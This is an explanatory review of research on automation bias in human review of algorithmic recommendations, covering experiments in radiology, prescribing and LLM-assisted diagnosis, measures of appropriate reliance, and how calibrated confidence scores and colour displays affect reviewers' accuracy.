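# Do uncertainty displays, alternative evidence and challenge prompts improve human review of algorithmic outputs?

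## How people review algorithmic recommendations, and where they fail

Hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies use algorithms to recommend an answer about a case but leave the final decision to a person. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a few paragraphs from a large language model (LLM). The person who checks it, here called the reviewer, can accept, change or reject it. Institutions keep reviewers, sometimes because a law requires it, and expect them to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this an assumption that "does not always hold true". Researchers have studied how this assumption fails ever since aircraft cockpits were automated, and newer experiments test whether changes to the screen or the procedure help people review better.

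### One review, step by step

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows the screens of software that helps radiologists read screening mammograms. The radiologist loads a mammogram and has the software evaluate it. The software then displays a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay on the image, and suggests a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading breast findings, and the grade guides what happens next. A woman with a 2 (benign) returns to routine screening, while a 4 (suspicious) usually leads to a biopsy.

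Suppose the software suggests category 4. The radiologist can switch off the heatmap and examine the edges of the mass and any areas the heatmap left uncoloured. She then weighs her findings against the suggestion and enters either the software's category or her own.

She can go wrong at more than one point in this sequence. She may never search the image because the answer is already on the screen, or she may search only where the colour is. She may also look at the right spot and still see a suspicious mass because the number 4 has shaped what she expects to see. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe earlier findings of this last kind, in which people followed wrong advice even though they had inspected all the information that contradicted it. Telling a reviewer to look again would help if she had skipped the search, but would do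 little if she had already looked. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, which can lead institutions to adopt training or new procedures that leave other causes unaddressed.

### What counts as a failure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Experimenters cannot directly observe how a reviewer thinks, but they can count how often reviewers accept or reject recommendations that the experimenters know to be right or wrong.

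| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A radiologist who studies the image carefully and independently reaches the same wrong category as the software has over-relied by the table's definition, but without automation bias. Some cases are hard enough that people make the same error without seeing the software's answer. To show that the recommendation caused the error, researchers need to measure how similar reviewers do on the same cases without a recommendation.

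The table also leaves out mistakes that occur when the software fails to flag a problem. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contradictory information, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In the mammography example, grading a benign mass as a 4 because the software suggested a 4 is an error of commission. Missing a tumour that the software left unmarked is an error of omission, which is probably harder to design against because there is no recommendation to question.

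Skitka's first experiment measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce, and how often they followed its wrong directives. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simplified flight simulation, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave directives on how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate, so they could find the correct answer by checking them.

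Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those who watched the instruments without an aid. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong.

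Participants in this experiment thought the aid's directives were about 82% accurate, when they were actually 94% accurate. They still followed its incorrect directives, so people who underestimate a system's accuracy evidently can still fail to check its output.

Lyell and colleagues found the same two errors in a medical task. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's medication list contained one dangerous error. The prescribing software correctly flagged the error in some scenarios, missed it and raised an alert about a safe drug in others, and checked nothing in the rest. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could consult a drug reference within the program.

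Students missed the dangerous error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with faulty software. They wrongly withheld the safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and 64.3% when the software raised a false alarm about it. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases measurably changed the bias.

### Professionals are not exempt

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which became a standard reference, examined reliance on a machine among practising specialists rather than students. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

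| Readers | Number | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups of readers were almost equally accurate. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of the mammograms right. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were higher than the true category, an error that in practice means unnecessary follow-up for women.

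These percentages should not be applied to a working clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, far more than a deployed system would, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. It is also unclear whether the high error rate raised or lowered the percentages. Readers who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious, so they might be more likely to miss rare errors in a real clinic.

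Another problem is that every reading in the table came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. In the prescribing experiment, the share of dangerous errors that students missed was 69.5 percentage points higher with faulty software than with correct software. Of that gap, 28.7 points are harm relative to working alone, and the other 40.8 are help the students did not get. For false alarms, nearly all of the gap is harm. Trained radiologists working unaided would probably not misgrade four mammograms in five, so a good part of the drop in the Dratsch experiment is presumably real harm, but we cannot tell how much from the experiment's design.

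Experiments that compare specialists' performance with and without AI do find harm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. These additional misses are errors of omission in Skitka's sense. The study was small, and its organisers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

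It is unclear how much experience protects readers from false AI findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined brain scans with and without AI findings. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without the AI finding and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. This suggests that experience protected them, but each group's results come from only 30 readings.

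A later mammography experiment suggests the opposite. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and his team in Milan shifted 30% of an AI's grades by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When six breast radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, they followed the altered grade in 36.1% of cases. The least experienced pair did so in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. Together, these results suggest that experience reduces the problem by an amount that varies with the task, and that it would be unwise to rely on experience as the safeguard.

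### Physicians with training in AI

A natural response is to teach reviewers about the weaknesses of the systems they use. The first trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half were offered ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic suggestions unaltered. The other half were offered suggestions that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

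Three physicians scored the responses without knowing which group each came from. The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar et al., 2025), assigns points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support and oppose each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. The group with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%.

The researchers report a difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), but subtracting one average from the other gives 11.6. The 14.0 comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect of the planted errors while allowing for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily leave the groups unequal in ways that affect how well they diagnose. If the group with the planted errors would otherwise have scored somewhat higher, adjustment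 widens the gap. Adjustment also widened the gap for the physicians' top-choice diagnosis, where accuracy was 90.5% against 76.1%, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3. The adjusted figures may well be the better estimates, but they depend on the choice of model, while the raw differences come directly from the physicians' scores.

Both figures probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion on the case it concerned, because they average over all six cases and only three contained a planted error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the raw gap on the other three would be about 23 points. Even that average includes physicians who never opened the suggestions.

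The trial provides limited evidence about the effect of training because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Twenty hours of instruction did not make these physicians immune, but it may still have helped them.

### Would a human colleague have done the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information from a human colleague would also mislead a physician. If so, the lower scores reflect how people take advice in general, whether or not it comes from AI, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial measured.

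The objection identifies a gap in the design. Both groups were offered suggestions from ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not a machine with a person. Settling the matter would require another group that received the same wrong suggestions, verbatim and on the same cases, attributed to a human colleague. If that group scored as badly as the group given wrong suggestions from ChatGPT, the cause would be advice-taking in general. If it scored better, the difference would measure the effect of the machine label. A group with no advice would also help, by separating the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of the help that right advice provides.

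Some evidence supports the objectors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The practical problem remains, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whichever source led to it, and a faulty system repeats its mistake to every reviewer who uses it. But if people mishandle advice from any source, changing how reviewers receive and weigh advice looks more promising than teaching them about the peculiarities of LLMs.

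### Changing the review itself

Dratsch, in the RSNA release, proposed showing readers the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, followed their first trial with one that tested a remedy. Most of the designs that researchers have tried intervene at one of four points in the reviewer's reasoning:

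- Uncertainty displays show how likely the system is to be wrong on the case at hand, so that the reviewer spends her effort where the recommendation is weakest.
- Alternative evidence puts the grounds for other answers on the screen, so that she compares explanations instead of looking for confirmation of one.
- Judge-first designs have her record an answer of her own before the recommendation appears, which gives her something to hold against it.
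- Challenge prompts ask her to find faults in the recommendation or reasons against it, and so turn her search towards evidence that she might otherwise pass over.

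## Telling better scrutiny from general distrust

A fall in over-reliance does not by itself show that people are reviewing better, though researchers often use it to judge remedies for automation bias. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation unread would have no over-reliance, but she would also reject every correct recommendation, and a reasonably accurate system makes many more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

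### What a warning can cost

In a hypothetical task with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer. The system makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. At baseline, reviewers accept 95% of the right recommendations and 75% of the wrong ones.

Suppose the institution tries two changes. A warning on the screen lowers both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points. A more selective design lowers only the second rate, to 50%.

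| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |
| Warning | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| Selective design | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

The warning reduces over-reliance, since reviewers accept 12 wrong recommendations instead of 15. But they reject 12 correct recommendations to catch those three errors, and would have made more correct decisions (80) by accepting everything.

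The same bookkeeping gives a general rule. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right. If acceptance of right recommendations falls by *a*, reviewers lose *pa* in accuracy. If acceptance of wrong ones falls by *b*, they gain (1 − *p*)*b*. The overall change is therefore

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*,

and accuracy improves only if *b*/*a* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a system that is right 80% of the time, acceptance of wrong recommendations has to fall more than 4 times as far as acceptance of right ones. At 95% accuracy it has to fall more than 19 times as far. Reviewers who start out accepting 75% of wrong recommendations can lower that rate by 75 points at most, so at 95% accuracy a loss of even 4 points on the right recommendations is more than they could ever win back.

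The rule is too lenient for tasks with more than two answers. A radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category may choose another wrong one. If the extra rejections lead to the right answer only half the time, the required ratio doubles.

It also counts all mistakes equally, though some often do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong recommendation did 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, equal falls in the acceptance rates for wrong and right recommendations would balance out when 95% of recommendations were correct. A hospital could reasonably accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer tumours, but it would still need to know how many correct recommendations it was rejecting, which the over-reliance figure doesn't show.

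### Separating discernment from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for yes-or-no judgements, puts a number on each of the two things that the warning and the selective design change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of right recommendations a reviewer accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong ones she accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A *d′* of zero means she accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, and a higher *c* means she is more reluctant to accept any recommendation.

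In the worked example, *d′* is 0.97 at baseline, 1.64 with the selective design and 0.59 with the warning. The warned reviewers became more reluctant to accept recommendations and less able to tell right ones from wrong ones. Reluctance alone would have reduced accuracy less. If *d′* had stayed at 0.97 while acceptance of wrong recommendations fell to 60%, acceptance of right ones would have fallen to about 89%. Reviewers would then have made 79 correct decisions, still fewer than the 81 at baseline.

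In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related split, dividing participants' shortfall from the best available score into two losses. They calculate the best score for someone who always makes the better choice between her own answer and the system's, and the best score for someone who follows the system as often as the participants did, but on the best-chosen cases. The gap between those scores is the loss from following the system too often or too rarely. The rest of the shortfall, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases.

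They applied this to an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the system more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the system less would have helped almost not at all.

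A general increase in trust can also be mistaken for better review. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that such indiscriminate acceptance raises accuracy whenever the system is more accurate than the person.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an apparent case of this. Adding explanations to a system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and explanations did not have a measurably different effect on whether participants followed right or wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

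### What experimenters count

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported the first without the second, although some of those may have used another measure that covers the same ground. The common measures are these:

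| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the system's, out of all answers | Whether the system was right, and whether the reviewer would have given the same answer anyway |
| Switching | Changes to the system's answer, out of cases where the first answer differed | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Final accuracy | Correct final answers, out of all answers | Whether the reviewer or the system deserves the credit |
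| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Changes to the correct answer, out of cases where the first answer was wrong and the system was right | How the reviewer handles wrong recommendations |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept, out of cases where the first answer was right and the system was wrong | How the reviewer handles right recommendations |
| Time and information looked up | Seconds per case, or sources opened | Whether the extra effort exposed any errors |

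The rate at which people agree with a system is an especially poor measure of how well they scrutinize it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every decision right if they override only its mistakes, but only a third right if they override only its correct recommendations.

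Time spent on a decision can also be a misleading measure of scrutiny. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, while others could explore evidence but saw no recommendation. Those who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before declaring that a theme was present than people who worked without AI. This changed the mix of their errors in a way that overall accuracy did not show.

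Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, come closest to measuring discernment when read together. Someone who never changes her mind has a perfect RSR but a RAIR of zero, while someone who always adopts the system's answer has a perfect RAIR but an RSR of zero.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 80%.

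With an RSR of 80% and a RAIR of 34%, these people mostly stuck with their first answers, so the high RSR alone is not evidence of vigilance. They did show some discernment, since they switched to correct advice 1.7 times as often as to wrong advice (34% against 20%). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this ratio as a separate measure, and a value of 1 would mean no discernment.

Advice that contradicted a person's answer was correct in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%. Per 100 cases, the advice led people to correct about seven answers and abandon about three correct ones, while they rejected correct advice about 14 times. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling good advice from bad and also used too little of it. Simply increasing distrust would have made these reviewers worse.

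Whether a remedy counts as a success can depend on the measure used. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think about a case before they can accept the recommendation, among the interventions that improve appropriate reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites the same technique as one that reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Both descriptions can be true of the same data, and the break-even rule determines whether the reduction in over-reliance outweighs the increase in under-reliance.

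### Recording a first answer changes the review

RAIR and RSR require a two-stage experiment, in which people answer, see the recommendation and answer again. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who matches the system followed it or reached the same answer independently. Even with the first answer, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures to cases where the person and the system initially disagreed, because someone who already agreed may not have relied on the system at all.

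In a one-stage experiment, reviewers see the case and the recommendation together, as they do with the mammography software. Researchers can compare these reviewers with an unaided group to measure how much the recommendations changed accuracy on average, but they can't tell which individual decisions changed.

The two-stage experiment alters the behavior it measures. A person who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, which may partly explain why Berger's participants so seldom switched. Judge-first designs, one of the proposed remedies, also ask reviewers to record a first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more stages, so most of this evidence about appropriate reliance comes from people already working under that remedy. A warning or a confidence score tested on them may have a different effect on a radiologist who sees the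 software's grade before she has formed a view.

### Doubting, checking and relying

None of the reliance measures shows why a reviewer rejected a recommendation. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that experiments tend to conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, which can fail to expose an error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

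A reviewer's trust in an output, scrutiny of it and decision to accept it do not always change together. A radiologist may doubt the software's category 4 grade but enter it anyway because the clinic is running late. Or she may reject the grade without looking at the image because she has heard that the software is unreliable. In the second case, over-reliance falls even though she has not scrutinised the output.

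Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims. They also tabulate 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. Nearly all measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers who report that a design made people "more critical" have therefore usually inferred this from what those people accepted.

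Language models make the measurement even harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the usual measures assume a single recommendation that is either right or wrong, and that the person's contribution can be cleanly separated from the system's. A physician who consults a chatbot may ask five questions, adopt one argument, ignore the conclusion and borrow the wording, which makes it hard to say whether she accepted the recommendation.

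Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's text survives into the final version, which parts people adopt and whether they open the sources. However, the amount of surviving text, like an agreement rate, only measures how much people accept. To measure discernment, researchers also need someone to mark which claims in the output were wrong, so that they can compare how often people keep true and false claims. That is feasible for a diagnosis but much less so for career advice, where there may be no correct answers to check against.

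### Planted errors at unrealistic rates

A good system makes few errors, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. If the suggestions in the Dratsch experiment had been right 95% of the time, only two of those for the last 40 mammograms would have been wrong, too few to learn much from. Experimenters therefore add errors deliberately, and these affect the results in two ways.

One is arithmetic. Suppose a design lowers acceptance of wrong recommendations by 25 percentage points and acceptance of right ones by 5, again in a task with two possible answers.

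| Share of recommendations that are right | Ratio *b*/*a* needed to break even | Change in accuracy from this design |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the altered half of Qazi's first trial) | 1 | +10 points |
| 70% (as in Dratsch's last 40 mammograms) | 2.3 | +4 points |
| 80% | 4 | +1 point |
| 95% | 19 | −3.5 points |

The reviewers behave identically in every row, but the design clearly succeeds in the first and fails in the last. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by reporting separately how often reviewers accept right and wrong recommendations, because an institution can then apply the rule with its own system's accuracy.

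That correction works only if people behave the same way when errors are rare, and they may not. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports on annotators who looked for targets that were rare in some batches and common in others. When targets were more common, annotators missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets.

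If reviewers treat wrong recommendations the way annotators treat targets, laboratory studies overstate both how many errors people will catch in practice and how many correct recommendations they will reject. This is an extrapolation from a labelling task.

### Two standards for success

An institution can hold a reviewed system to two standards. The reviewed decisions should be more accurate than the system's own, or the review adds no accuracy. They should also be at least as accurate as an unaided person's, or the institution would do better to switch the system off. Performance is called complementary when the reviewed decisions are more accurate than both.

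Suppose the reviewers in the worked example would get 70 of 100 cases right without help. They get 72 right with the warning, and the system alone gets 80. An evaluator who compared them only with unaided reviewers would consider the arrangement a success. There may be good reasons to keep the reviewers, for instance if the law forbids full automation or if somebody has to answer for the decision, but the institution would make eight fewer correct decisions in every 100 than if it used the system alone.

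*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both comparisons to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

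The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as most reviewers do. The result depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI that was 73% accurate gave people the same kind of help on different tasks. When classifying bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

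Sometimes, though, the reviewer can add almost nothing. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a different hotel-review experiment and found that even a perfectly rational person, choosing between her own answer and the AI's, would have done only slightly better than the AI alone. So no change to the screen could have produced much complementary performance.

The 2024 analysis is now mostly of historical interest because it covers few generative systems. Its average also hid a change over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss relative to the better of the person and the AI.

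The same team's follow-up, however, again found a loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than unaided people (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

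AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so errors remain possible. The results also vary so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict what will happen in a particular hospital or agency.

The two syntheses differ on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, whereas *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI provided explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the latter finding as exploratory. People improve on their solo performance whenever they follow a stronger system more often, so the result could reflect better judgment about when to follow the AI or merely more acceptance of its outputs. Final performance cannot distinguish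 the two.

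## Confidence scores and colour signals

A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, that estimates how likely a recommendation is to be right. Unlike a general warning, it changes from case to case, so it could help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. That depends on how good the score is and whether the reviewer can do anything useful with the doubtful cases.

### Where the number comes from

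An image classifier usually computes a number for every possible category, and the numbers add up to 100%. The category with the highest number becomes the recommendation, and its number becomes the confidence score. The same calculation produces the recommendation and the score, so a fault in it can distort both.

Language models are harder to score. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers can turn those probabilities into a score, but the probabilities partly reflect wording. A model that is equally likely to write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction" splits its probability between them, although the diagnosis is the same. Developers can instead have the model answer several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they agree, but this takes more computation. They can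 also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

These methods can give very different confidence scores for the same answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a task in which a person described a puzzle piece and a language model had to pick it out. The token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but the model picked the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each candidate piece was, its estimates came much closer to its real accuracy.

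Designers often replace the confidence percentage with a colour or a word, but there are no agreed thresholds for doing so. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that some earlier experiments treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, recommendations scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a group of cases. A single recommendation is either right or wrong, so its score can't be checked without many similar cases.

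The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the cases into bands by confidence score, compare each band's average score with the share of its recommendations that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of cases in band *m*, *N* is the total number of cases, accₘ is the share of recommendations in the band that were correct, and confₘ is the band's average score. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. For the token probabilities in the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues report an ECE of 0.44, the difference between 97% confidence and 53% accuracy. The ECE was 0.15 for the confidence estimates they asked the model to give.

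A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 cases and shows 80% beside every one of them. Its ECE is zero, but a reviewer who wants to find the 20 errors learns nothing about where to look. She needs discrimination, which means that right recommendations tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. (Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss was about the person's choices; here the word describes the score.)

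Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Confidence scores can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. The three systems below make identical recommendations and differ only in the scores they display. Each is right on 95% of one group of 70 cases and 45% of another group of 30, or 80 of the 100 cases overall.

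| Scores displayed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 cases | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the 70, 45% on the 30 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 60% on the 70, 50% on the 30 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

The scores in the last row are badly calibrated, but they separate the two groups just as well as the scores in the middle row do. An institution with records of past cases could correct them by relabelling 60% as 95% and 50% as 45%. Relabelling can't correct the top row, because every case there has the same score. An institution that asks a vendor only for calibration figures could therefore buy a score that doesn't help its reviewers. In the puzzle task, even the better-calibrated estimates had an AUROC of only 0.65.

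### Who takes over the doubtful cases

The system in the middle row has calibrated and fairly discriminating scores. A reviewer using it could accept all 70 recommendations marked 95% and decide the 30 cases marked 45% herself.

| | 70 cases at 95% | 30 cases at 45% | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 66.5 | 13.5 | 80 |
| Reviewer who gets 60% of the doubtful cases right | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
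| Reviewer who gets 40% of the doubtful cases right | 66.5 | 12 | 78.5 |

(The task must have more than two possible answers. With two, a system that was right 45% of the time could improve by giving the opposite answer.)

Both reviewers respond to the scores in the same way, so an experimenter who measured only whether their trust followed the scores would rate them equally. But one improves on the system's results and the other makes them worse, depending on whether they get more than 45% right on the cases where the system is weak. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. A reviewer who would get 90% of the easy cases and 40% of the doubtful ones right is 75% accurate alone but makes the results worse here, while one who would get 60% right on both kinds of case improves them despite being much less accurate alone.

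This explains a 2020 result that shaped much of the later work. In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people a confidence score for each prediction. By Fregosi and colleagues' account, participants trusted predictions more when the score was above 80% and grew sceptical when it was below 60%. Trust shifted as intended, but decisions did not improve. Poelitz and colleagues explain that the participants, like the reviewer who gets 40% of the doubtful cases right, also struggled with the cases on which the system had low confidence.

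If that is the obstacle, a better display won't remove it. Doubtful cases have to go to someone who is good at them, or the reviewer needs information the system lacks. A radiologist who can order another scan may do much better on a doubtful mammogram than one who can only look at the same image again.

Taking over a case completely is also a crude response to a low score. With six possible answers, a recommendation that is right 45% of the time is far better than a guess, so a reviewer with no firm view should probably keep it.

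### The same display with better and worse systems

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers tested whether the usefulness of a confidence score depends on the system that produces it. Each of 135 online participants sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each photograph, participants gave their own answer, saw an image classifier's advice, answered again and then learned the correct category.

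Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, whose accuracy on these images was well below, about equal to or above the human average. Half the participants saw only the classifier's top category, highlighted in a fixed green. The rest saw the categories shaded from white to dark green according to the classifier's confidence in each.

| Classifier | Effect of shading on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect of shading on the odds of changing the first answer |
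|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About equal | No significant effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

These figures are odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller than they look. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the shading would lower accuracy to about 64% with the worst classifier and raise it to about 73% with the best.

With the best classifier, people who saw the shading changed their answers less often and did better. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the shading let people who were sure of their own answer ignore the classifier when its confidence was low. With the worst classifier, the shading led people to change answers they should have kept. A manager who judged the display by how often people used the advice would therefore have preferred it with the worst classifier, where it did harm.

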